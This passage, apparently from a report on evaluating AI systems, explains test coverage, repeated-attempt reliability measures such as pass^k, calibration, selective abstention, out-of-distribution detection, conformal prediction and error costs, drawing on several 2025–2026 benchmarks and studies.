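Clusters of similar passages can also serve as bins. In *Methodological Framework for Quantifying Semantic Test Coverage in RAG Systems*, Broestl, Struever and colleagues (2025) convert passages and test questions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so that a program can measure how similar they are. Their basic score is the average similarity between each passage and the nearest test question, not the share of bins that contain a test. They warn that a score of 100% would be undesirable, because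 the questions would then match the documents exactly.

For one company's product documentation, 31 test questions scored 69.4% for coverage. After a language model wrote extra questions for the neglected topics, the score rose to 77.6%. A rise was to be expected because the new questions came from the passages that the old ones missed, and Broestl and colleagues didn't test whether the new questions found more errors. In another experiment, they mixed a document about birds into an investment fund's prospectus and kept only questions about the fund. The bird cluster scored 43.2% and the two fund clusters about 87%, so the method can at least find a topic that the tests neglect.

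It also discards questions that are unlike any of the documents. Some of these are irrelevant, but others may be the requests a system most needs to handle well, such as a customer's question that the documentation doesn't cover.

Clusters of real user requests would avoid this bias towards the documents. An evaluator could group 10,000 logged requests into 50 clusters and count the clusters that contain a test. If 40 do, the tests cover 80% of the clusters. If the other ten contain only 3% of the requests, coverage weighted by usage is 97%. Both figures are worth reporting, since clusters can also be weighted equally or by usage. However, large clusters may hide rare requests. The car-wash question would probably be grouped with other questions about short trips, so one test about walking to a bakery would count as covering it.

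The evaluator needs evidence that filling the bins finds more errors, however the bins are defined. *M$^3$-Test* cites earlier work on neuron coverage, which measures how much of a network's internal activity the tests trigger, and notes that increasing it did not reliably improve defect detection. The paper therefore judges a test suite by the failures the suite exposes. For clusters of requests, an evaluator could build two test sets of equal size, one chosen at random from the logs and one chosen to fill the clusters. People who don't know the clusters could then count the different kinds of error that each set finds.

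## Right once and right every time

A system that passes a test once may fail it the next time. The coverage gap uses routine accuracy as its baseline, which only makes sense if the system handles routine cases reliably, and a score of 96% doesn't establish that. System A might get the same 960 of its 1,000 routine cases right every time and the other 40 wrong every time. Or it might have a 96% chance of getting each case right, so that a different 40 or so go wrong on every run. Users can learn which cases not to give it in the first situation, but in the second, any routine case could go wrong.

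### Counting repeated attempts

Evaluators use two measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ succeed. If every attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

With a 98% chance per attempt, pass@4 is almost exactly 100%, while pass^4 is $0.98^4$, or 92.2%.

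Pass@k suits work that someone can check easily. A programmer with good automatic tests can ask for four versions of a function and keep one that passes. Pass^k is the better measure for an agent that sends out invoices overnight, since nobody is there to pick the good attempt. The same multiplication applies to a long task in which every step has to be right. Rojas (2026) warns in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks. If the steps are independent, this is true of tasks with at least 17 steps at 96% accuracy, or at least 35 at 98%.

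Real failures cluster on certain cases, so the simple formulas are usually wrong for a whole test set. If the system has a chance $p_i$ of getting case $i$ right on each try, pass^k is the average of $p_i^k$ over all cases, which is not the same as the average chance raised to the power $k$. Three systems with the same accuracy illustrate this.

| Where the errors fall | Single attempt | pass^4 | pass@4 |
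|---|---|---|---|
| Every case has a 98% chance | 98% | 92.2% | 100.0% |
| 4% of cases are coin flips, and the rest are always right | 98% | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| 2% of cases are always wrong, and the rest are always right | 98% | 98% | 98% |

When failures cluster in particular cases, pass^k rises and pass@k falls. For a given average accuracy, pass^k is lowest when all cases are equally likely to fail and highest when each case always has the same result. System A's pass^4 must therefore be between 85% and 96% on routine cases and between 37% and 78% on edge cases. The gap between the two could be anywhere from 7 to 59 points, compared with 18 points on single attempts.

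The evaluator can only find out by running the cases repeatedly. If there are more than $k$ attempts per case, say $n$ attempts with $c$ successes, the usual estimate of pass^k for that case is

$$\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no failure. With seven successes in eight attempts, pass^4 comes to 35/70, or 50%. Raising 7/8 to the fourth power gives 59%, and this shortcut is too high on average.

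### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a benchmark in November 2026 that applies this strict standard to easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related versions. In one prompt, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

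Under the main measure, family pass^4, a model passes a family only if it gets all four versions right in all four attempts, or sixteen correct answers in total. Of the 18 models tested, the top five scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and solved every family when allowed four tries, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Some smaller models did far worse, and the lowest score among the twelve models in the main chart was 18.6%.

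If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors independently, it would get sixteen answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The top models did much better than that, so their errors must cluster. At 97% accuracy, a model makes about 65 errors in the 2,176 answers the exam requires. A family pass^4 of 85.8% means these errors fall in about 19 families, with three or four in each, whereas independent errors would have affected about 52 families.

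Kelly and colleagues compare family pass^4 with the score when four tries are allowed, and treat the difference as ability that a model has but doesn't use consistently. The difference ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points. This interpretation is reasonable for the top models, because they rarely fail, but weaker for the worst ones. A model that can't count the mugs but guesses at random between three plausible numbers will be right at least once in four tries about 80% of the time.

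Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas reports that 31% of all wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path, and 23% from miscounting objects. This is partly because 316 of the exam's 544 prompts (58%) include an image. After allowing for this, models were about twice as likely to answer incorrectly when a prompt had an image as when it didn't. More reasoning time helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols.

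The selection rule also affects the scores. Before accepting the first prompt of a family, the researchers gave it four times to each of five models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They kept the prompt only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Reviewers also had to agree that the task was easy to explain, that people could solve it without expertise, and that a failure would look absurd. A prompt that each model gets wrong 1% of the time has an 18% chance of passing the first filter, while one they each get wrong 20% of the time is almost certain to pass.

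The exam includes only prompts that a model had failed, so it underestimates how reliably models answer easy questions in general. If only one in five candidate prompts had passed the filter, and the top models always answered the rejected ones correctly, their average family pass^4 over all the candidates would be about 97%. The filter is fairly mild for the strongest models, though, because a mistake by the small Flash-Lite was enough to admit a prompt.

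The prompts are easy for people but aren't routine cases, because hardly anyone needs to know the colour of the third letter in a neon sign. The exam shows that strong models can be unreliable on tasks that look trivial. That is a good reason to check routine cases too, but the exam doesn't measure accuracy on them.

### Everyday tasks, three times each

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tests common requests, which are closer to what users mean by routine. It sorted more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants into clusters and used descriptions of the largest clusters as starting points for 100 tasks. A typical task comes with 188 files, such as emails, receipts and calendar exports, some of which are out of date or contradict each other. Twelve models attempted the tasks in five harnesses (the software through which a model reads files and takes action) and at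 three levels of reasoning effort. Each combination of model, harness and effort attempted every task three times, for a total of 53,100 runs.

The average success rate was 44.4% for a single attempt, 61.2% for at least one success in three attempts, and 28.2% for success in all three. GPT-6 Astra had the best single-attempt rate, at 62.5%. The table divides the tasks by how many of the three attempts succeeded, and the last row shows the split expected from independent attempts at Astra's success rate.

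| | All three right | One or two right | None right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models and harnesses | 28.2% | 33.0% | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.8% | 26.3% | 24.9% |
| Independent attempts at 62.5% | 24.4% | 70.3% | 5.3% |

Astra's results on repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. It got half the tasks right every time, failed a quarter every time, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who repeats a failed task will therefore often get another failure.

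None of this shows up in the average. When Koc and colleagues compared the three attempts as three separate tests, the overall success rate typically varied by only 2 points. A benchmark score that hardly changes between runs is therefore not evidence that a model gives the same user the same result twice.

The measured inconsistency is probably too high, however, because part of it comes from the judge, another model (GPT-6.1 Sol) that graded 90 of the tasks. An attempt passed only if it met every criterion, and the judge agreed with people on 89.9% of 278 individual criteria. In a separate check, it graded the same 40 submissions repeatedly and gave six of them both a pass and a fail. If an agent did perfect work every time and the judge wrongly failed one submission in twenty, the agent's pass^3 would be 86%.

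The criteria are also stricter than many users would be. One task was to choose a restaurant for a dinner party and name the files that determined the choice. Agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts but passed only 152, mostly because they left out a source. A user who only needed the restaurant would have found them very dependable.

A benchmark without a judge model also shows a wide spread, so judging errors can't be the whole explanation. Help Net Security's *macOS is becoming a proving ground for AI agents* (2026) describes MacAgentBench, which has 676 tasks in Mac applications. A script checks the final state of the machine and always returns the same verdict for the same state. The best setup solved 85.2% of the tasks at least once in four tries and 58.6% all four times, so its results were mixed on more than a quarter of the tasks.

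### What improved between 2024 and 2026

Accuracy has risen quickly over the last few years. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) at Princeton University tested whether consistency has risen with it. They ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service, and the researchers used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contain errors.

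Each model attempted every task five times with the same wording. It then attempted them with five paraphrases of the instructions, with simulated technical faults, and with altered data formats. For the repeated runs, the researchers calculated

$$\text{outcome consistency} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$. A task counts as 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two.

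| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Same outcome on repeated runs | Low in all models, with little progress |
| Coping with technical faults and changed formats | Close to the maximum in most models |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Large differences between models, with modest gains in the newest |
| Stated confidence that matches the success rate | Clearly better in recent models |
| Higher confidence on tasks that succeed | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
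| Keeping to the rules of the task | Far fewer violations in the newest models, though wrong charges and refunds remain common |

Overall reliability, which combines the scores for consistency, robustness and confidence, improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA over 24 months. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* lists the same findings, but it is the project's own online dashboard, so it isn't independent confirmation. It adds that an agent can be reliable on open-ended tasks but struggle with customer service, or the other way round.

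Rabanser and colleagues point out that, oddly, most models coped well when a tool returned an error, but some did worse when a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". The measure for rewording is accuracy on the paraphrases divided by accuracy on the original wording, capped at 1. If System A scored 90% on paraphrased routine cases and 96% on the originals, it would get 0.94. Like the coverage gap, this ratio misses losses on some tasks when gains on others offset them. The cap also biases the score slightly downward, because chance can lower it but can't raise it above 1.

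The overall score depends on choices that a user might not share. Only a third of the consistency score depends on whether the agent succeeds or fails. Another third depends on whether it takes the same actions in the same order, and the rest on whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. An auditor may care about all of these, but many users care mostly about the first. The evidence also comes from a single agent setup on each benchmark, and 26 airline tasks is a very small sample.

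Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they can solve a task in more ways. A simpler explanation is that the formula gives a perfect consistency score to an agent that is too weak to do a task and fails it every time.

### Does consistency follow from accuracy?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues at IBM and MIT reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (February 2026). They gave nine models 100 questions from each of six datasets. They asked each question in 24 configurations, varying the paraphrase, the worked examples, the temperature (which controls how much chance enters an answer) and the added noise. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer in all 24.

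Robustness rose by 1.05 points for each point of performance, and performance accounted for 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On IMDB, where models classify film reviews as positive or negative, they scored 95% to 97% and gave the same answer in every configuration for 81% to 94% of the reviews. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues infer that models become robust at a task as they master it, and that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring and improving robustness separately.

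Accuracy and consistency are bound to be connected to some degree, since a model with 100% accuracy in every configuration must also be perfectly consistent. The researchers therefore calculated how often a model would be consistent by chance, which for IMDB was 33% to 54%. The models were well above this baseline. But the baseline assumes that a model is equally likely to get every question wrong, which for a given accuracy produces the fewest questions with 24 right answers in a row. A model will beat it if its errors cluster at all on particular questions. Astra was clearly inconsistent on ShellBench, yet its results there were twice the same kind of baseline.

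The two sides' results are also closer than their conclusions suggest. On Humanity's First Exam, the top five models had 96% to 98% accuracy and passed 80.5% to 92.4% of the families. The figures for IMDB are almost the same, although one test requires 16 right answers and the other 24 matching ones. Kelly and colleagues call their result a substantial deficit, while Ashury-Tahan and colleagues say that robustness is "effectively achieved" as models approach high performance. Whether 85% or 90% is enough depends on what happens in the remaining cases.

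The Princeton results don't contradict the correlation either. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared easy and hard datasets and found low consistency on the hard ones. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency on agent tasks that models still often fail, as the correlation would predict. The studies also measured different things. The first used short classification questions in many forms, and the second used repeated runs of long tasks.

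Researchers disagree about whether consistency improves on its own as models get better. Rabanser and colleagues saw accuracy rise for two years with little gain in consistency, and conclude that developers have to work on consistency directly. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues expect consistency to improve without such work as models master each task. Both could be right if consistency improves mainly when almost no failures are left. To settle the question, someone would have to follow agents on the same tasks until they rarely fail.

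The correlation is not precise enough for an evaluator judging one system. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, two models in the IBM and MIT study scored one point apart, but gpt-oss-120b was robust on 78% of the questions and gpt-oss-20b on only 56%. The study also included no closed commercial models. System A's score of 96% means its routine pass^4 is between 85% and 96%, and the evaluator has to run the routine cases several times to find out where.

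## Whether a system can tell when a case is beyond it

System A gets 22% of its edge cases wrong, but it would do less harm if it passed those cases to a person. To do this, it needs a confidence score, which estimates how likely each answer is to be right. The simplest score is the probability that the model assigns to its own answer. The developer sets a threshold, and the system declines every case that scores below it.

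### Answer coverage and selective risk

Answer coverage is the share of cases that the system answers itself. Most papers just call it "coverage", but it has nothing to do with test coverage, the share of operating conditions that the tests reach. Selective risk is the error rate among the answered cases:

$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{cases answered}}$$

Suppose System A answers only the 120 edge cases it is most confident about and gets 6 wrong. Its answer coverage is 120 out of 200, or 60%, and its selective risk is 6 out of 120, or 5%. The 80 cases it declines include the other 38 errors and 42 answers that would have been right.

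Each threshold gives a different pair of figures, and the risk–coverage curve plots them all. These are some invented points on System A's curve, including the one above:

| Edge cases answered | Wrong answers | Answer coverage | Selective risk | Risk with perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 20% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 80 | 3 | 40% | 3.8% | 0% |
| 120 | 6 | 60% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 160 | 20 | 80% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
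| 200 | 44 | 100% | 22.0% | 22.0% |

If the confidence scores were unrelated to correctness, the risk would be about 22% at every threshold. With a perfect ranking, it would stay at zero until the system had answered all 156 cases it gets right. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average risk over all levels of answer coverage.

On the 120 edge cases it answers, System A is right 95% of the time, one percentage point below its routine accuracy of 96%. A developer could truthfully report that one-point gap, even though people have to handle 40% of the edge cases. An evaluator should therefore report the share of cases the system answered in each test set alongside the two accuracies.

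Comparisons between systems have the same problem. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) points out that accuracy on the answered questions does not show how much coverage was given up to reach it, and compares methods by their risk at the same coverage. A rival that answers 40 edge cases and gets one wrong has half of System A's risk, but System A would match it with a stricter threshold.

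The 5% error rate is also uncertain, since the Wilson interval for 6 errors in 120 answers runs from about 2% to 10%. As with the worst group, the evaluator should choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure the risk on another.

Ordinary accuracy gives a developer no reason to build a system that declines to answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) explains that a scoring rule that treats mistakes and declined questions alike encourages guessing, because any chance of being right is better than none. If the rule instead penalises mistakes, so that a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and declining scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%.

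### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores are calibrated if they match accuracy on average, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. They discriminate well if right answers get higher scores than wrong ones.

A system can be well calibrated without being able to tell which of its answers are likely to be wrong. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.6. Likewise, if System A reported 78%, its accuracy on edge cases, for every one of them, it would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use its scores to choose which 120 cases it should answer.

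A model can also discriminate well between right and wrong answers but be poorly calibrated. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) illustrates this with one right and one wrong answer, where the right one gets the higher score but both scores are far too high. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same combination in several families of language models. Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If answers given with 99% confidence are right 80% of the time, the developer can relabel 99% as 80%. Relabelling keeps the answers in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination.

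The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect discrimination, and 0.5 is no better than chance. System A's curve corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.84. Yona and colleagues find that published values for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85, though many of these come from older models such as GPT-4.

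With values in that range, a system that declines cases to avoid errors also loses many right answers. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 was wrong 25% of the time, and cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. System A similarly gives up 42 of its 156 right answers (27%) to reduce its risk from 22% to 5%.

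Yona and colleagues suggest a third option besides answering and declining, which is to give the answer and say it is uncertain. The reader then keeps the information and knows to check it. This is less useful when another program acts on the output, because that program still needs a rule for uncertain answers.

The timing of the confidence score also matters. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its confidence on mathematics problems before and after solving them. The AUROC was 0.50 before and 0.79 after. In this test, a developer who wanted to send hard problems to a stronger model without paying for a first attempt would do no better using the model's forecast than choosing at random. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton found that calibration in agents has improved more than discrimination.

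### A threshold set on routine cases

Developers usually have many routine cases and few edge cases, so they tend to set the threshold on routine ones. Suppose the developer of System A chooses a threshold at which the system answers 900 of the 1,000 routine cases and gets 18 wrong, a risk of 2%. At the same threshold, it answers 160 of the 200 edge cases and gets 20 wrong, a risk of 12.5%. If edge cases make up 2% of use, the overall risk is only 2.2%, so someone who monitors the overall figure will hardly notice the problem.

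One cause is that a model can be less accurate on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones at the same confidence. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) showed this with a small language model trained to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. They tested it on an equal mix of Wikipedia questions and questions from one of five other datasets, such as trivia or news. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on the Wikipedia questions and about 45% of the time on the others.

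When Kamath and colleagues required 80% accuracy on the answered questions, the model could answer 48.2% of the mixture. They then trained a second, simple model to predict whether each answer was right, using the first model's probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. This raised coverage to 56.1%, while a perfect ranking of the answers would have allowed 74.9%. The second model was trained partly on unfamiliar questions of a different kind from those in the test. Trained only on familiar questions, it still reached 53.7%, so most of the gain did not depend on the unfamiliar ones.

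The ranking can also get worse. Zheng, Li and colleagues (*Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition under Domain Shift*, 2026) trained small models to find the names of people, organisations and places in company filings, then tested them on financial news and on general tweets. The table shows the share of sentences in which one of these models made at least one mistake.

| Text | Error rate on all sentences | Error rate on the most confident ones |
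|---|---|---|
| Company filings | 34.3% | Below 2%, for the top 40% |
| Financial news | 58.8% | About 15–25%, at low answer coverage |
| General tweets | About 95% | No usefully large group with few errors |

No threshold would have helped the model on tweets, because there were hardly any correct sentences to select. This case is extreme because the model had only half a billion parameters and the text had little to do with finance.

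A developer who compared confidence scores only on filings would have picked the wrong one for tweets. The probability of the model's whole output had the highest AUROC on filings, at 0.84, but its AUROC on tweets was only 0.63. The probability of just the words in each name had an AUROC of 0.80 on filings and 0.72 on tweets. Zheng and colleagues think the whole-output score dropped more because most of the output is brackets and labels in a fixed format. The model gives these a probability near 1 on any text, which hides its lower probabilities for uncertain names.

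Another problem arises when the number of possible answers changes. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, studied models that choose from a fixed list, for example to sort a bank customer's message into one of 77 types. They set thresholds on familiar tasks and on two stand-ins for unfamiliar ones, aiming for a risk of at most 10%. They then ran 27 tests per model, with three training runs for each of nine kinds of shift.

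When the score was the top option's probability, the smaller model exceeded the target in 15 of the 27 tests and the larger one in 5. A learned score that also used the number of options and the lead over the second choice reduced these counts to 5 and 3. Saeed and colleagues suggest a plausible reason, which is that a single threshold on the top probability doesn't suit both short and long lists of options. The 27 tests share many of their cases, so the counts are only a rough guide.

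Counting the tests that exceed the target can also make a model look more useful than it is. When Saeed and colleagues lowered the target to 5% and set thresholds on familiar data alone, the small model never exceeded the target because it declined every unfamiliar case.

Thresholds sometimes still work on new data. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), thresholds set on one collection of long factual answers kept the risk broadly near its target on another, perhaps because the two collections test a similar skill. An evaluator can't assume that a threshold will work or that it will fail, and has to measure selective risk on the edge set with the threshold the system will use in practice.

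### Do language models decline the right questions?

A chatbot can also decline in words, without a threshold. It might do so because the question has no answer or because the model would get the answer wrong, and a method that handles one of these cases may not handle the other. Kamath and colleagues tried to use confidence to spot questions that the given passage didn't answer, and scored 54.0%, barely above the 48.9% for always choosing the more common label. Unanswerable questions look just like answerable ones, and a model trained only on answerable questions gets all the unanswerable ones wrong.

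*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. One question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the researchers made ordinary problems unanswerable by deleting the information before the final question. A response counted as declining to answer if it expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing.

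Larger models declined to answer barely more often than small ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models decline 24% less often on average, and some filled in the missing facts. These models are from the generation of GPT-4o and o1, and the judge's scores matched human scores only 88% of the time.

Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight newer models in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions about findings in Arctic research, each in two versions. One version offered the right answer, three wrong answers and the option to abstain. The other replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one, so the model should have abstained. Each model answered both versions of every question three times at high reasoning effort.

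When the right answer was among the options, models abstained between 0.0% (ChatGPT 5.6 Terra) and 63.0% (ChatGPT Astra) of the time. Removing the right answer raised abstention rates by an average of only 5 percentage points, and the increase was statistically significant for only two models, Astra (11.1 points) and Claude Fable 5.1 (10.8 points). A model's abstention rate on unanswerable questions alone would therefore mostly have reflected how often it abstains in general.

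Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention as an error when the right answer is listed, which is harsh because a model that can't identify the finding should abstain rather than guess. The published figures imply that when Astra picked an answer from a list that included the right one, it was right about nine times in ten, so its many abstentions may have been sensible. Its weakness was in the version without the right answer, where it still chose a wrong one about a quarter of the time. Language models also wrote and checked the questions, so some of the answers marked correct may be wrong.

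Other tests have found the same pattern. In *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks about concepts that don't exist, the models that declined these questions most often also tended to decline more questions about real concepts. An evaluator who tests whether a system declines when it should therefore needs both kinds of question.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to check whether the input looks like the training data, regardless of the system's answer. An out-of-distribution detector scores how unusual each input is. A common method represents every input as a list of numbers and measures its distance to the nearest examples in a reference set of familiar inputs. Saeed and colleagues use this method and treat an input as unknown if its distance is above the 95th percentile for familiar inputs.

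The detector can either flag a familiar input, which is a false alarm, or miss an unfamiliar one. A cut-off at the 95th percentile sets the false-alarm rate at about 5%. The miss rate depends on what the unfamiliar inputs are like, so the developer can't know it in advance.

Inputs close to the training data are the hardest to detect, because their distances overlap with those of familiar inputs. Suppose a detector checks chest X-rays, and images like the training data have distances that average 10 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The 95th percentile is then 13.3. If other kinds of image have the same spread, the detector finds these shares of them:

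| Input | Average distance | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays like the training data | 10 | 5% |
| X-rays from a second hospital | 12 | 26% |
| X-rays of children, when the training images show adults | 14 | 64% |
| Photographs of dogs | 18 | 99% |

To catch 90% of the second hospital's X-rays, the developer would have to lower the cut-off to 9.4, and the detector would then also flag 61% of the ordinary X-rays. A detector tested only on dog photographs would look excellent but be of little use to the hospital. The evaluator should therefore report which unfamiliar inputs the test used, and include some that are close to the training data.

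Even a good detector produces many false alarms if unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 cases are unfamiliar, and the detector catches 80% of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It flags 16 unfamiliar cases and 49 familiar ones, so about three-quarters of its alarms are false.

The developer also has to decide what counts as familiar. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the example of a traffic-sign reader for European cars. A Chinese sign is outside the operational design domain, so the car has no guarantee of safety. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training pictures is inside the domain but unfamiliar to the model. Both may trigger the detector. The developer can fix the problem with the rare sign by collecting more pictures of it, but the Chinese sign means the car is outside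 the region it was designed for.

Some shifts are visible only across many cases. If a news sorter suddenly receives mostly sports articles, each article still looks ordinary. Saeed and colleagues compared how often the model gave each answer in groups of 50 cases with how often it usually did, and detected 95% to 99% of such shifts. Detectors based on confidence or distance missed them.

### Novel inputs and wrong answers

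A system can still be right about an unfamiliar input. Suppose a perfect detector flagged all of System A's 200 edge cases and none of its routine ones. If the system declined every flagged case, it would avoid 44 errors but lose 156 right answers, and its 40 errors on routine cases would remain. If it declined only the 80 edge cases where its confidence was lowest, it would avoid 38 errors and lose 42 right answers.

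Experiments show that models can be right on unfamiliar cases and wrong on familiar ones. The model that Kamath and colleagues tested answered 40% to 50% of the questions correctly in most of the unfamiliar datasets, so they considered it too cautious to decline every unfamiliar question. It was also wrong on about 19% of the familiar ones. In the tests by Saeed and colleagues, distance from the familiar data was almost useless for predicting errors, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger one. Some of the distant tasks were easy, while the models gave confident wrong answers to some knowledge questions that looked familiar. The shift towards one type of news article, which their other detector found reliably, didn't lower accuracy at all.

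The car-wash question probably resembles the training data of models that get it wrong, so a detector that measures distance from that data would likely not flag it.

Novelty is still useful for flagging a whole source of cases. When 95% of a model's outputs on tweets contain an error, someone should notice that the texts are tweets before looking at the confidence of any single answer. Zheng and colleagues recommend checking for severe shifts first and applying a confidence threshold second, but they leave testing this order to future work.

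### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to a model's output without assuming that its confidence scores are any good. Instead of one answer, the system gives a set of candidate answers that contains the right one in, say, at least 90% of cases. The method works like this:

1. Collect 99 cases with known answers that the model didn't train on.
2. For each case, record how improbable the model considered the right answer.
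3. Sort these 99 scores from low to high and take the 90th as the cut-off.
4. For a new case, include every answer whose score is at or below the cut-off.

The right answer to the new case also has a score. If the new case is of the same kind as the other 99, that score is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking of all 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. If it is, the set contains the right answer.

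The argument depends on the cases being exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 cases is equally likely. A shift breaks this assumption. If the 99 cases come from one hospital and the new one from another whose X-rays are harder for the model, the new score will tend to be higher than the old ones. The right answer will then be missing from the set more than 10% of the time, and this will not show up in the calculation.

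The guarantee also limits errors only across all cases, so the error rate can be higher on the cases the system answers. Suppose a system answers only when its set contains a single candidate. If 50 of 100 cases have such a set, and these include all ten sets that lack the right answer, the guarantee still holds, but ten of the 50 answers are wrong, a selective risk of 20%. Saeed and colleagues tried this rule with a 10% target under shift, and the error rate on answered cases averaged 24.5% for the smaller model and 12.1% for the larger one. The rule, rather than the shift, may explain part of the excess.

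Conformal risk control aims to control selective risk directly. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that chooses the threshold allowing the most answers while keeping an upper limit on the error rate within the target. System A made 6 errors in 120 answers, which would not meet a 5% target because the upper limit at 90% confidence is about 9%. With no errors, 45 answers would be enough to meet it.

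This guarantee also holds only if the cases are exchangeable, and only on average across all of them. When Salem and colleagues changed only the mix of question groups between setting the threshold and testing it, the error rate exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. With a separate threshold for each group, the error rate never exceeded the limit in 500 trials on one benchmark, but the share of questions answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, one of the models declined every question.

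A developer can restore the guarantee for a new source by setting the threshold on labelled cases from that source. A second hospital can probably supply a few hundred X-rays with confirmed diagnoses. But a 5% error limit requires at least 45 answered cases with no errors, and for a rare disease even that many may take years to collect.

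## From a measured gap to a decision to rely on the system

People who decide to rely on a system because of its test results usually reason roughly like this:

1. The edge set resembles the edge cases that will come up in use.
2. We know what share of cases will be edge cases.
3. We know what each kind of error costs.
4. The system and its use will stay as they were during the test.
5. Therefore, we can rely on the system for this use.

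Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because they give only an expected cost, which somebody still has to compare with the cost of doing the work another way. Suppose an insurer wants System A to settle claims without a person checking them. Staff now do this for €6 a claim, including the cost of their mistakes, and System A would cost almost nothing to run. The insurer should then switch only if the system's errors cost less than €6 per claim on average.

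### What an error costs

An accuracy score counts every error equally. In 10,000 claims with 2% edge cases, System A gets 392 of the 9,800 routine claims wrong and 44 of the 200 edge claims. Edge cases therefore cause 10% of the errors. Now suppose a mistake costs €20 on a routine claim and €1,000 on an edge claim, or 50 times as much. The total cost in euros is

$$392 \times 20 + 44 \times 1000 = 7{,}840 + 44{,}000 = 51{,}840$$

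Edge cases cause 85% of this cost. It comes to €5.18 per claim, so System A is 82 cents cheaper than the staff.

| Cost of an edge error compared with a routine one | Edge cases' share of errors | Edge cases' share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 10% | 10% |
| 10 times | 10% | 53% |
| 50 times | 10% | 85% |
| 500 times | 10% | 98% |

Weighting errors by cost can reverse a comparison between systems. Another system that gets 97% of routine claims and 70% of edge claims right makes 354 errors and has higher overall accuracy than System A (96.5% against 95.6%). But 60 of those errors are on edge claims, and the total cost is €65,880. The forum post *the benchmark trap* describes a similar mismatch in weather forecasting, where researchers score models against a standard dataset because it is available, rather than by the losses utility companies face.

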